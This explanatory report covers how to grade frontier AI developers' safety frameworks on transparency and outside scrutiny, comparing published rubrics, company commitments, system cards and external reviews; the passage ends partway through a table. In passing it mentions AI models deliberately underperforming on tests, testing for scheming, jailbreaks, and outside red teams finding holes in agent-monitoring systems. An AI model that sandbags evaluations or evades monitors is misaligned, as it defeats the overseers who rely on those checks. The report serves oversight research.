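# Transparency and outside scrutiny as criteria for grading AI safety frameworks

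## Safety frameworks, grading rubrics and the case for outside checks

An AI safety framework is a developer's written policy for identifying, assessing and limiting catastrophic risks from its AI models. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. Researchers and campaign groups now grade these documents with rubrics, which are sets of criteria scored on a scale. Each rubric includes criteria for assurance, or whether outsiders have grounds to believe that the framework would work and that the company is following it.

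### What a framework contains

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual components of a safety framework. The developer names the ways its models could lead to a catastrophe, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or loss of control over the model. It describes how it will test for the capabilities that would make these outcomes possible. It lists the safeguards it will use at each level of capability. Finally, it explains who in the company is responsible for carrying this out. Alaga and colleagues count an outcome as catastrophic if it causes at least 10,000 deaths or $100 billion in damage, a threshold they admit is somewhat arbitrary. There is no universal standard for acceptable risk, so each developer sets its own.

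The key part of a safety framework is the threshold, a level of capability or risk that triggers safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

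In 2026, OpenAI applied the Critical threshold for the first time, to a model called Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical capability in cybersecurity. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it said that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. The stronger safeguards therefore applied.

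### How much more the company knows

Most of that sequence took place inside OpenAI. The August announcement rested on internal evaluations from the previous few days, along with expert assessments, and OpenAI had reached its conclusion the night before. Under the framework, an internal body called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership can approve or reject them, with a committee of the board overseeing the decision. OpenAI can also change the rules. Eleven days after the first Astra announcement, Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. (A grader should always write down which version is under review.)

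Anthropic supplied a starker case the same month in a 186-page risk report, a document in which a company argues, with evidence, how much risk its models pose. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that Anthropic had built two successors to its Claude Mythos 5 model and that its staff were heavily using the stronger one. The risk report also disclosed that the classifiers meant to catch bioweapons-related content were off for 11 months for exchanges with contractors, which numbered 133 million (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic Risk Report*). Anthropic deserves some credit for disclosing this, but a careful reader of its published policy could not have discovered it, and the public learned of it when Anthropic chose to report it.

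Economists call this an information asymmetry. Governments, customers and everyone else exposed to the risk depend on judgments they cannot repeat. Alaga and colleagues conclude that companies should not "grade their own homework", and that governments, advised by academics and civil society, should have the final say on whether a framework is adequate. Even a company that is trying wholeheartedly to write and follow a good framework may have blind spots, and if it has none, outsiders still need some reason to trust it.

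### Where the grading started

In October 2023, shortly before it hosted an international AI safety summit, the UK government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a set of 42 practices that it encouraged but did not require developers to follow. Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI released their safety policies the same day at the government's request. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues, a Cambridge-led group of 15, then compared the policies with the practices in *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*. They gave a company two points for each practice it met, one for each it may have met and none for each it failed to meet. At least two people assigned and checked every score.

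Anthropic scored highest, with 82% of the available points, and Meta lowest, with 48%. A "maybe" earned half marks, so these figures are not exactly the share of practices each company met. None of the six companies did particularly well on sharing information with governments, and none met the practice of inviting outsiders to assess the data that goes into their models. All six met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, but Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that this practice was too vague. This is a useful warning for people drafting criteria, because a criterion that every company meets does not help to compare them.

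In May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), lists three outcomes: companies manage their risks, they are accountable for doing so, and their approach is "appropriately transparent to external actors, including governments". Two paragraphs give the details of the transparency outcome.

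In Paragraph VII, companies promise to be publicly transparent about how they carry out the other commitments, with two exceptions. They may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it would reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. They should still share the withheld details with trusted parties, such as their home governments, "as appropriate".

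Paragraph VIII commits companies to explaining "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing the risks of their models, the adequacy of their framework, and their adherence to it. The words "if at all" greatly weaken this commitment, because a company that lets no outsiders take part can keep it by saying so.

Twelve companies later published frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by a research group that evaluates AI models, lists accountability as a shared feature, meaning that companies intend to set up internal and external oversight. Results are harder to find, and the International AI Safety Report's *Second key update* (2025), written by independent experts, describes implementation as potentially "mixed".

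### Three rubrics

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, built their rubric around categories that roughly match the three Seoul outcomes. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, produced a much more detailed rubric. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used it to score all twelve published frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The *AI Safety Index* (fourth edition, July 2026) is the broadest of the three. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute, is a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology.

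| | Alaga and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 7 criteria, 21 indicators | 65 weighted criteria in 4 dimensions | 37 indicators in 6 domains |
| Scale | A to F for each criterion | 0 to 100% for each criterion | A+ to F for each domain |
| Evidence | Depends on method: survey, expert workshop or audit | Text of the framework only | Public material to 3 June 2026, plus a company survey |
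| Graders | Outside experts or auditors | SaferAI researchers | Panel of seven experts |
| Companies graded | None (a proposal with sample grades) | 12 | 9 |
| Main home of assurance | Transparency; external scrutiny | Risk governance | Risk assessment; information sharing; risk governance |

Only Alaga and colleagues treat assurance as a category of its own, with two criteria and five indicators. For transparency, graders check whether the commitments are clear and comprehensive, and whether the company gives its reasons for them. For external scrutiny, they check whether independent experts review the framework and whether third parties audit how the company implements it. An A means the framework fully satisfies the criterion and the effort is clearly proportionate to the stakes, and an F means it fails completely. Every criterion uses the same generic grade descriptions, so graders must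 decide for themselves what a C in external scrutiny looks like. Alaga and colleagues concede that the middle tiers may be hard to tell apart, and they advise against a single overall grade.

Stelling and colleagues leave less to the grader's judgment. They provide a checklist for each criterion and support the score for each of the 780 pairings of company and criterion with quotations and reasoning. The permitted scores are 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. They are closer together at the ends because the difference between nothing and a bare mention matters more than small differences in the middle. Firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

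Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The benchmark comes from industries like aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades of practice, and Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational. Even a company that copied the best provision among its peers on each criterion would score only 54%. Two cautions apply to the rankings. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an AI company that came third. They also graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but by July 2026 Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4, which has sections on risk reports, redactions and external review.

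The Future of Life Institute collects evidence on each of its 37 indicators, but the panel grades whole domains, and each expert decides how much weight an indicator deserves. The information sharing domain, for instance, covers reporting serious incidents to governments, publishing the standing instructions that steer a chatbot, and endorsing a 2025 statement on superintelligence. A company's grade there is evidence of its general openness, but readers can't tell from it how well the company does on assurance.

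The institute took the four indicators for the Index's frameworks domain, and much of the evidence, from SaferAI, though its own panel did the scoring. Agreement between the Index and SaferAI on frameworks should therefore count for less than agreement between two separate investigations.

### Three distinctions a grader needs

Transparency is how much outsiders can learn about what a company has committed to, why, and what its assessments found. Alaga and colleagues set a demanding standard for it. They want a framework described fully enough that a third party could implement it independently, much as scientists describe a method so that others can replicate it. External scrutiny is a separate step, in which people who don't work for the company examine the framework.

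A company can be very transparent with little outside scrutiny, or the reverse. It might publish hundreds of pages that no qualified person ever tests against the underlying data, or open its records to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement and publish almost nothing. In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire) would evaluate its models from a secure environment on OpenAI's premises. This is a form of outside scrutiny that involves access the public does not get.

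An adequacy review examines whether the framework, and the way the company carries it out, is enough for the risk. A compliance review, called an audit when it is more formal or the law requires it, examines whether the company does what the framework says. A company could pass an audit every year on a framework whose thresholds are too high to catch a dangerous model before release, while another could write an excellent framework and not follow it.

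The two reviews need different people and different timing. Alaga and colleagues want experts to review a framework when the company drafts it and whenever the company changes it, and auditors to return regularly, perhaps once a year. Some outside work is neither kind of review. OpenAI, for example, asked its embedded assessors to evaluate model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. Their findings could help a grader judge whether the framework is adequate, but the grader should not record them as an audit of whether OpenAI follows it.

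The hardest distinction to apply is between a written commitment and actual practice. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (also called a system card, which reports a model's tests, limits and safeguards), even though its framework committed it to sharing evaluation results. A grade based only on the framework's text would still give xAI credit for that commitment.

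SaferAI deliberately scores only the text of companies' safety frameworks. It used all public documents in an earlier round, but stopped because a framework is a standing commitment while a research paper may describe something a company did once, because big companies publish more than small ones, and because model cards vary too much to compare. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that, as a result, they may underrate a company with strong practices but thin documentation, and overrate one that makes good promises but doesn't follow through. They also score whether a commitment is present, regardless of its quality. A company could promise third-party audits, hire auditors with little expertise or independence, and still score well.

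The Future of Life Institute's panel grades safety frameworks as published, and in the risk assessment domain it also looks at the tests that companies have run. The institute relies on public material and on a survey that only five of the nine companies answered. It cannot verify what companies tell it, so it has to assume that official reports are truthful.

Alaga and colleagues' rubric mixes what a company promises with what it does, perhaps unintentionally. It defines external scrutiny by whether the framework "includes explicit commitments" to periodic examination by third parties, which a grader can check by reading the framework. But its two indicators are whether experts actually review the framework and whether third parties actually audit its implementation. A company that promised annual audits and held none would do well on the definition and badly on the indicators. Anyone using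 this rubric has to choose between the two readings and say which one they chose.

The choice can change which company ranks higher. Meta scores 21% and Google DeepMind 20% on SaferAI's text-only scores, partly because Google DeepMind's wording leaves it more discretion over its commitments. In the Future of Life Institute's overall grades, Google DeepMind gets a C and Meta a D+. Some of the difference must come from the later date of the Institute's grades and from domains unrelated to frameworks, but someone who saw only one ranking could get a different idea of which company is more careful than someone who saw only the other.

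Neither exercise can settle the matter. Stelling and colleagues point out that, without independent auditing, external parties cannot tell whether a company does more than it writes or less. This is the strongest practical reason to make outside checks a separate criterion in a rubric, since they affect how far every other grade can be trusted.

### The questions in order

A grader does best to start with public information, because an auditor needs a stated commitment to check against. At each step, the grader should note whether the evidence is a promise or a record of something done.

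1. What has the company published about its framework and its test results, and could a stranger work out from it what the company has committed to do?
2. When the company makes a threshold determination, deciding that a model has or has not crossed a line, does anyone outside review that decision?
3. What has the company undertaken to tell governments, and how soon?
4. Does an independent party audit whether the company follows its framework?
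5. What has the company withheld, on what grounds, and who outside has seen it anyway?
6. Did the outside reviewers have the access, skill, time and freedom to publish that they would need to find a problem and report it?
7. What grade does the evidence support for each criterion, and how confident can the grader be in it?

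## Grading what a company publishes about its framework and its test results

A company publishes its framework once and revises it occasionally, but it publishes test results for each model, usually in a system card. The two deserve separate grades because a company can write a clear framework and report its tests badly, or the reverse.

### Could a stranger follow the framework?

Alaga and colleagues break the transparency of a framework into clarity, comprehensiveness and rationales. For clarity, they want language that is precise, concise, consistent and free of jargon. They worry that two people could read an imprecise commitment and understand the company's promise differently. A grader can test for this by having two people read the framework separately, write down what the company would do if a model got a particular test result, and compare their answers. If they disagree, the wording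 is probably too loose.

Most of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed set thresholds using phrases like "meaningful uplift" (extra help that a model gives to someone trying to cause harm) without specifying how much help is meaningful. OpenAI was more exact about AI self-improvement. One of its thresholds is a generational jump in model quality, such as from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. Readers could still disagree about what counts as a generation, but they would be looking for the same thing.

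Comprehensiveness concerns gaps in what a company publishes. Alaga and colleagues expect a company to describe how it identifies risks and which test results count as a pass or a fail, and ideally to publish the results of any audits or expert reviews. Companies can differ greatly in how much they disclose. On protecting models from theft, Amazon filled nearly three pages and named the encryption standards it uses, while xAI stated only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Stelling and colleagues gave Amazon 74% for this and xAI 0%.

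The demanding part of the indicator is the test that a third party could carry out the framework from its description. To apply it, a grader can imagine handing the document to a competent rival company that has a new model and no way to phone the people who wrote it. The rival would need to know:

- which risks to test for, with which tests, and how often;
- what result triggers stronger safeguards;
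- what those safeguards are, and how well they have to work;
- who makes the decision, and what happens if the safeguards aren't ready.

Some frameworks are specific enough on some points for an outsider to follow. Naver, a South Korean technology company, specified testing every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold. But seven of the twelve companies scored 10% or less on how often they test. The frameworks are weaker still on how well safeguards have to work. None of the twelve companies scored above 10% for measurable targets for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards). Without such targets, another company could install the same filters and not know whether they were good enough.

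Every company fails the test when it is applied strictly, so a strict pass or fail can't be used to compare them. The test works better for listing gaps. The grader writes down each point at which the rival would have to guess, and gives higher marks to companies that leave fewer and less important guesses.

A company should publish its rationale for its main design choices, or link to it. Google DeepMind did this for one of its security recommendations. It reasoned that theft of a model that can speed up AI research could have long-lasting consequences, because someone with unrestricted access to the model might use it to build still more powerful ones. Readers who think the recommended security is too weak can dispute that reasoning. OpenAI and Meta only partly explained how they chose which risks to track. They published the criteria a risk must meet, such as being plausible and severe,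 but did not explain why the risks they left out fail those criteria.

A bad reason still counts as a rationale. Alaga and colleagues have a separate criterion, credibility, for whether the reasoning is sound, so a grader who marks down weak arguments under both criteria penalises the company twice.

### Rewriting a discretionary clause

Besides setting vague thresholds, a company can keep a commitment loose by leaving open whether it will act at all. For example, Google DeepMind wrote in version 3.0 of its framework that safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable) "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring", meaning by what it observes after release.

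Nobody outside could ever show that Google DeepMind had broken this clause. If it updated nothing for three years, it could reply that it had not deemed an update necessary. Here is a version that an outsider could check, with intervals chosen only for illustration:

> We will review the safety case for every deployed model that has reached a Critical Capability Level. We will do this at least once every six months, and also within 30 days of confirming that someone has bypassed the model's safeguards. Within two weeks of each review, we will publish its date, the name of the body that approved the outcome, and any changes, or state that we made none.

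Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. The rewritten clause has a trigger, a deadline, a responsible body and a public record. It doesn't dictate what a review must conclude, so the company could review a safety case, decide it was fine, leave it unchanged and still comply.

Companies have some decent arguments for discretion. Nobody yet knows which safeguards will work best on future models, so Stelling and colleagues accept that flexible wording may be pragmatic. Detailed commitments can also create legal liability, which matters more now that some laws let governments fine a company for breaking its own framework. A company with loose public wording could still be accountable if an independent auditor verified what it does in practice.

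A grader shouldn't treat every "may" as an evasion. A company that "may" use one of several testing tools keeps discretion over a minor choice. But under its framework, xAI "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if risks are "material and unjustifiable". This leaves the most important safeguard to xAI's discretion, under a condition it does not define.

### Why old versions matter

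Companies are expected to update their frameworks. METR lists provisions for updating among the common elements of safety policies, and Alaga and colleagues give credit for regular revision. Revision becomes a problem when a company replaces one document with another and leaves readers to find the differences. xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were scoring them, and Anthropic published version 3 of its policy soon after, so readers could compare the old and new texts line by line.

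| Company and revision | Before | After | Clear public reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | A commitment to have outside red teams test safeguards | xAI "may" give vetted red teams unredacted versions of its publications | No |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Immediate notice to law enforcement | "we may notify" | No |
| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | Up to three named councils with oversight roles | An "appropriate governance function" | No |
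| Google DeepMind, version 2.0 to 3.0 | AI research speeding up substantially, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate | Research speeding up substantially from "historical rates" | No |
| Anthropic, version 3, February 2026 | A commitment to pause even if competitors do not | No such commitment | Yes |

xAI's changes look small on the page. Its February text used "would" for commitments, and the August text used "may" throughout. An outsider who read only the August version would see a company keeping its options open, which is common, and would not know that it had earlier promised more. Stelling and colleagues lowered xAI's scores for outside verification of safeguards, escalation procedures and information sharing as a result.

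In Google DeepMind's case, the loss of the names matters because outsiders can make specific inquiries about a named body. A journalist can ask who sits on the AGI Safety Council, and an auditor can request its minutes, but it is hard for either to follow up on a reference to an "appropriate governance function".

Sometimes an old version contains a commitment that the current one lacks. In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI provided for a team to look for new categories of risk and acknowledged that its existing list was almost certainly incomplete. By the time of SaferAI's assessment, none of the twelve companies, including OpenAI, scored above 10% for committing to look for unknown risks. A reader with only the current texts might conclude that the industry had never considered the idea.

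xAI's thresholds are a more troubling case. According to Stelling and colleagues, its February draft set specific capability thresholds. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model's performance on cybersecurity tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. The final framework, in August, no longer contained them. xAI may have had a good reason, since companies write drafts in order to change them, and it may have decided that the numbers measured the wrong thing. But without a published explanation, outsiders can't tell whether xAI fixed a bad threshold or removed one that its model had crossed.

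Anthropic followed a better process when it revised its framework, even though the change was unpopular. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and published extensive reasoning for the decision. One reviewer on the Future of Life Institute's panel thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". A grader can agree and still give Anthropic high marks for explaining the revision, because the damage should count toward the effectiveness grade. If it also lowered the transparency grade, companies would have less reason to explain themselves the next time they weakened a commitment.

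A good change log lists each substantive change, the old and new wording, the reason, and the date it took effect, and the company should keep earlier versions online beside it. Where a company has no change log, the grader has to make one, which means saving a dated copy of every framework. Revisions can come quickly. Anthropic's policy, for example, went from version 3.2 at the end of April 2026 to version 3.4 by July. Noting any major model release close to each change also helps. Stelling and colleagues caution that a weaker document does not prove weaker behaviour, because a company might tighten its internal practice while simplifying its public text.

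### What to look for in the test results

A framework gives the plan, and a system card should show what happened when the company applied it to a particular model. A grader should be able to find:

- the tests the company ran, the exact version of the model it tested, and the danger each test is supposed to detect;
- how hard the company tried to draw out the model's capabilities, and whether safeguards were on at the time;
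- the results, with their margin of error, beside the threshold and a useful comparison such as the scores of human experts;
- the company's reason for going ahead, including any serious disagreement among the people who interpreted the results;
- the date of publication, next to the date of release.

Elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's capabilities, is easy to overlook. A low score on a dangerous task may mean that the model can't do the task, that the testers gave it poor instructions or too few attempts, or that its safeguards made it refuse. Only the first is reassuring, because a determined attacker will try harder than a careless tester and may find a way round the safeguards. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *STREAM (ChemBio)* that some developers have published results only for models with safeguards already applied. Such results can make a model look safer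 than it would be after a successful jailbreak.

STREAM, a standard that McCaslin and colleagues proposed for reporting AI safety tests, is the most detailed checklist available to a grader. They developed it with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. The first version covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemical and biological risks. It leaves out red-teaming and studies of how much a model helps human volunteers. They expect that extending it to other dangers, such as cyberattacks, would be fairly easy.

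The standard has 28 criteria in six groups: the threat a test is relevant to, how the test works, elicitation, the model's performance, a baseline for comparison, and the interpretation of the results. Some criteria are alternatives, depending for example on whether a human or another model graded the answers, so at most 23 apply to any one test. For each criterion, a report gets partial credit if it includes a minimum set of details and full credit if it also includes most or all of a longer set.

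Several of the criteria cover more than test scores. A company should state in advance what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and what evidence would prove its conclusion wrong. It should also report how long its staff had to interpret the results before release, because evaluators often work under intense time pressure.

### How three system cards measured up

The standard has had one careful trial, in which Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied it to the cards for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They report the results in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* For most tests, two of them scored the card separately, and then all three settled any differences. They also sent their assessments to the companies for comment. All three cards date from spring 2025, before STREAM existed, so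 the companies could not have written them to meet the standard.

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one card, and eight of those were fully met for at least one test. No single card came close to that total. The o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in the Claude 4 card and 5 of 19 in the Gemini card. These were among the most detailed cards of the time.

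None of the cards met the remaining seven criteria. None had an example test question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of what would prove the company's conclusion wrong. Readers most need the last two to judge whether they can trust a reassuring result.

A missing detail about a test can mislead readers about its results. The Virology Capabilities Test, created by the biosecurity group SecureBio, has models troubleshoot laboratory problems. OpenAI used a form of the test with one correct choice per question, and both o3 and its predecessor o1 scored 59%, suggesting no progress. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended form, in which a model must pick out every correct choice, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. The easier form may have been unable to show the difference. SecureBio published its recommended method only after the o3 system card came out,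 so OpenAI could not have been expected to follow it, but a sentence on the limits of the easier form would have helped readers. OpenAI did clearly explain a similar change to another test in the same card.

Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could learn that it was better than those models but not whether it was dangerous. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications, Gemini outscored the experts on three tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. The experts took a harder form of the virology test, so that comparison is rough. Showing that a model performs below human experts is a natural way to rule out a risk, but without the expert scores, readers of the model card could not see that this argument was no longer available.

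The Claude 4 card included results from a private set of 33 questions on biological weapons but no example question. Readers therefore could not tell whether the questions required looking up facts or planning a project, abilities that carry very different risks. Reed and colleagues think that one sample question, redacted if necessary, would have given readers much of what they needed while keeping the rest of the test private.

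STREAM measures only how well a company reports its tests, so a weak test described in full detail can score very well, and an excellent one can lose points for leaving out the number of questions. If a company can't publish a detail for safety reasons, McCaslin and colleagues give credit when an independent body has seen it and vouches for it in the card.

Graders have less guidance for other kinds of evidence. METR published a post on the subject in June 2025, *What should companies share about risks from frontier AI models?* A year later, after a pilot in which METR assessed risks at several companies, its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* still called for clearer standards on what companies disclose to assessors and to the public.

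A grader should ask the company before recording that something is missing. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, from Stanford CRFM, scores AI companies on a wide range of disclosures and invites each company to submit a report. For the 2025 edition, its researchers had to gather the information themselves for six companies, including Anthropic and xAI, and they used an AI agent to look for anything they had missed. They also found that companies were engaging less with the index than before, so a grader should plan on doing most of the searching without the companies' help.

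### When the company publishes

Customers can learn what they are using from a system card published on release day, but by then it is too late for anyone outside the company to object before the release. The delay is especially serious for models whose weights anyone can download, because a company usually cannot undo such a release.

Companies could often publish earlier, because they have relevant evidence long before release. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) starts from the Seoul commitments, in which companies agreed to assess risks before and during training, "as appropriate". Peter Wildeford, co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* that the public should hear about new capabilities sooner after companies notice them, so that it has longer to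 prepare.

Early results are often rough, so a company that published every worrying test score the day it came in would raise some false alarms. A short early notice, followed by a full card, would address most of Wildeford's concern. OpenAI did roughly this with its first announcement about Astra in August 2026, which came more than three weeks before the firm conclusion.

Regular reporting is another answer. Anthropic's current policy is to publish a risk report every three to six months, whether or not it has a model to release. This matters because companies use new models internally first, and risks such as sabotage or theft can arise before a public launch. The Future of Life Institute found that only OpenAI disclosed how the timing of outside tests related to internal use, and OpenAI said outside testing did not finish until after a period of broad internal use. A grader should therefore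 try to record when staff began using the model widely, when the public got it, and when the company published the results. For most companies, the first date will be unknown, and the grade should reflect that.

### Promises to publish, and what companies published

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on their promises to disclose test results, and the scores for transparency of evaluation results ranged from 0 to 77%. Anthropic scored highest because it committed to sharing summaries with the public, governments, its staff and its board. OpenAI and Microsoft each scored 64%. OpenAI promised to publish the factors behind its deployment decisions, but only "for major deployments", and it did not commit to alerting anyone if a model reached its Critical threshold. Google DeepMind scored 43% and did not commit to publishing its results. All these scores include a zero for non-interference,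 because no company promised to let outside reviewers publish freely.

A separate criterion covered public reporting on risks more generally. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI each scored 75%, and Google DeepMind 25%.

These scores describe frameworks from 2025. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta all published new versions in spring 2026, but OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and xAI's of August 2025 were still current when the Future of Life Institute stopped collecting evidence in June 2026. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. Those ratings are a better starting point for comparing companies today, but each one still needs to be checked against the version of the framework now in force.

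Even an up-to-date score measures only what a company promises, which may differ from what it does. xAI earned 75% for public risk reporting, the same as Anthropic, even though it had released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card. It published the card only on 20 August, the date of the framework that earned the score, so the lapse predates that framework.

Google DeepMind, by contrast, did more than its framework promised. It scored 25% because it listed the capabilities it tracks but did not commit to publishing system cards. Yet it did publish a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and despite the card's gaps, Reed and colleagues chose it as one of the three most informative they could compare. Ranking the two companies on their promises alone would have put xAI well ahead on openness, even though xAI released its leading model before publishing a card for it.

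A grader should give two marks, one for what the framework commits the company to publish and one for what the company published with its last few major releases. The second mark should reflect three things: whether each release had a card, how the card's date compared with the release date, and how many of the items above it contained. A card that arrives weeks late deserves some credit, but less than one published in time to be useful. If there is room for only one mark, it should be for the publication record, because readers can learn about a model from a published card even if the company never promised one, but they learn nothing about it from a promise the company didn't keep.

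## Grading outside review of whether a model has crossed a danger threshold

The rest of a framework depends on the company's threshold determinations. If OpenAI finds that a model falls below its High threshold, the safeguards tied to that threshold don't apply, even if they are well designed.

A company that finds its own model has crossed a danger threshold can face a delayed release, expensive security and lost sales, while much of the harm from wrongly finding that it hasn't would fall on other people. The Future of Life Institute argues that this gives developers a reason to under-report alarming results or pick lenient tests. This can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, because results near a threshold tend to be ambiguous and staff with a launch date may prefer the interpretation that lets them keep it.

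A grader should look hardest at findings that a model has not crossed a threshold. A company might exaggerate a model's powers for publicity, but declaring a threshold crossed usually burdens the company. A negative finding avoids that burden and attracts little attention. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 concluded that the model "does not have a plausible chance of reaching a High threshold" for AI self-improvement. That may well be right, but a reader can't check it without knowing a lot about OpenAI's internal tests.

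### Four kinds of review

In the lightest form of outside review, experts comment on the test plan. They can point out that it lacks a comparison with human specialists, or that the testers intend to put too little effort into drawing out the model's capabilities, and the company can still fix the problem easily. But they can't tell from a plan whether the company ran the tests properly or interpreted the results fairly.

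METR's review of gpt-oss, the open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025, belongs mainly here. METR's *Updates*, a dated list of its publications, describes a summary of its recommendations for OpenAI's Preparedness experiments on the models and OpenAI's follow-up. Publishing the advice next to the response is good practice because readers can see what the company did about each recommendation. But the review covered OpenAI's methodology, so a grader shouldn't record it as METR's endorsement of OpenAI's conclusion about how dangerous the models were.

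Independent testing goes further, because outsiders run their own tests and may find a capability that the company missed. But a poor score can have several explanations. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, it had to consider whether the model was deliberately underperforming. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an automated review of the model's reasoning suggested it was not, and that OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" made METR more confident that its measurements weren't misleading. Even a test run entirely by outsiders can therefore depend on information that only the company has.

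Testers also tend to answer a narrower question than the one the company has to decide. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, did not find that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophe through scheming than the models it was compared with. This comparison is useful evidence, but a threshold is supposed to mark an absolute level of danger.

Replication means that outsiders repeat the company's own tests, or at least reanalyze its data. It can expose mistakes in how the company ran, scored or reported the tests. But if a test measures the wrong thing, repeating it faithfully will produce the same misleading result.

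The fullest kind of review covers the company's whole argument, from the threats it considered to the conclusion it drew, and lets reviewers check it against non-public evidence. They can find a gap between two pieces of evidence that each look fine alone, or notice that the company states its conclusions more confidently in the public version of a report than in the internal one. But they still depend on what the company gives them, so the argument may look sound if the company withholds an unfavorable result and they have no way to search for it.

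These four kinds of review run roughly from weak to strong, but a grader should judge the review that took place, not its label. Three weeks of expert testing can be a stronger check than a quick read of a long report. The best arrangement combines them, since reviewers can judge an argument much better if someone independent has also tested the model.

### What companies promise, and what they do

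Few companies commit to any of this in their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on whether third parties vet or contribute to the protocols for capability tests, and none got more than 25%. Anthropic scored highest for letting third parties replicate the tests, with 50%, followed by OpenAI with 25%, but both kept discretion over whether replication would happen. Anthropic's score predates version 3.0 of its policy.

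Outside checks on safeguards are even rarer. They matter to threshold decisions because once a model crosses a threshold, the company usually has to judge whether its safeguards are good enough to go ahead. OpenAI and G42 each scored 25% on outside verification that safeguards against misuse are sufficient, for external processes that were optional. Anthropic scored 10% for saying it would seek outside input. Anthropic scored 50% on outside replication of safeguard stress tests because it committed to sharing evaluation materials publicly. OpenAI scored 25% on this criterion, and the other ten companies scored 10% or less.

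Some companies have since done more than those texts required. METR lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks stress-testing the company's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. The outsiders found new vulnerabilities in both exercises. A grader can credit both companies for this under actual practice, but it is weak evidence of whether they would let outsiders in again.

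The Future of Life Institute's Index sensibly has separate indicators for review and for testing. "Independent Review of Safety Evaluations" covers whether a company commissions outside experts to verify the accuracy and integrity of its dangerous-capability tests, and to assess their quality and the company's interpretation of them. "Pre-deployment External Safety Testing" covers whether unaffiliated experts get meaningful access to the model before its public release. A company that lets outsiders test its model but shows nobody its own data can do well on the second indicator and fail the first.

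The July 2026 edition lists independent review as "Not Mentioned" for all nine companies. Yet by 3 June, when the Institute stopped collecting evidence, METR had published three reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, each examining Anthropic's evidence and reasoning. This may be because the Index assesses each company through a flagship model, which for Anthropic was Claude Opus 4.7, while METR's reviews covered earlier models. The entry may be correct for Opus 4.7, but a reader could easily take it to mean that no outsider had ever reviewed Anthropic's safety evaluations. Graders should look for reviews in the reviewers' own publications as well as in system cards, and note which models each one covers.

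The entries for testing before release vary much more:

| Company and model | Outside testers or advisers named | Details of access |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AI Security Institute | Pre-release versions, with the model's full written reasoning for the alignment tests |
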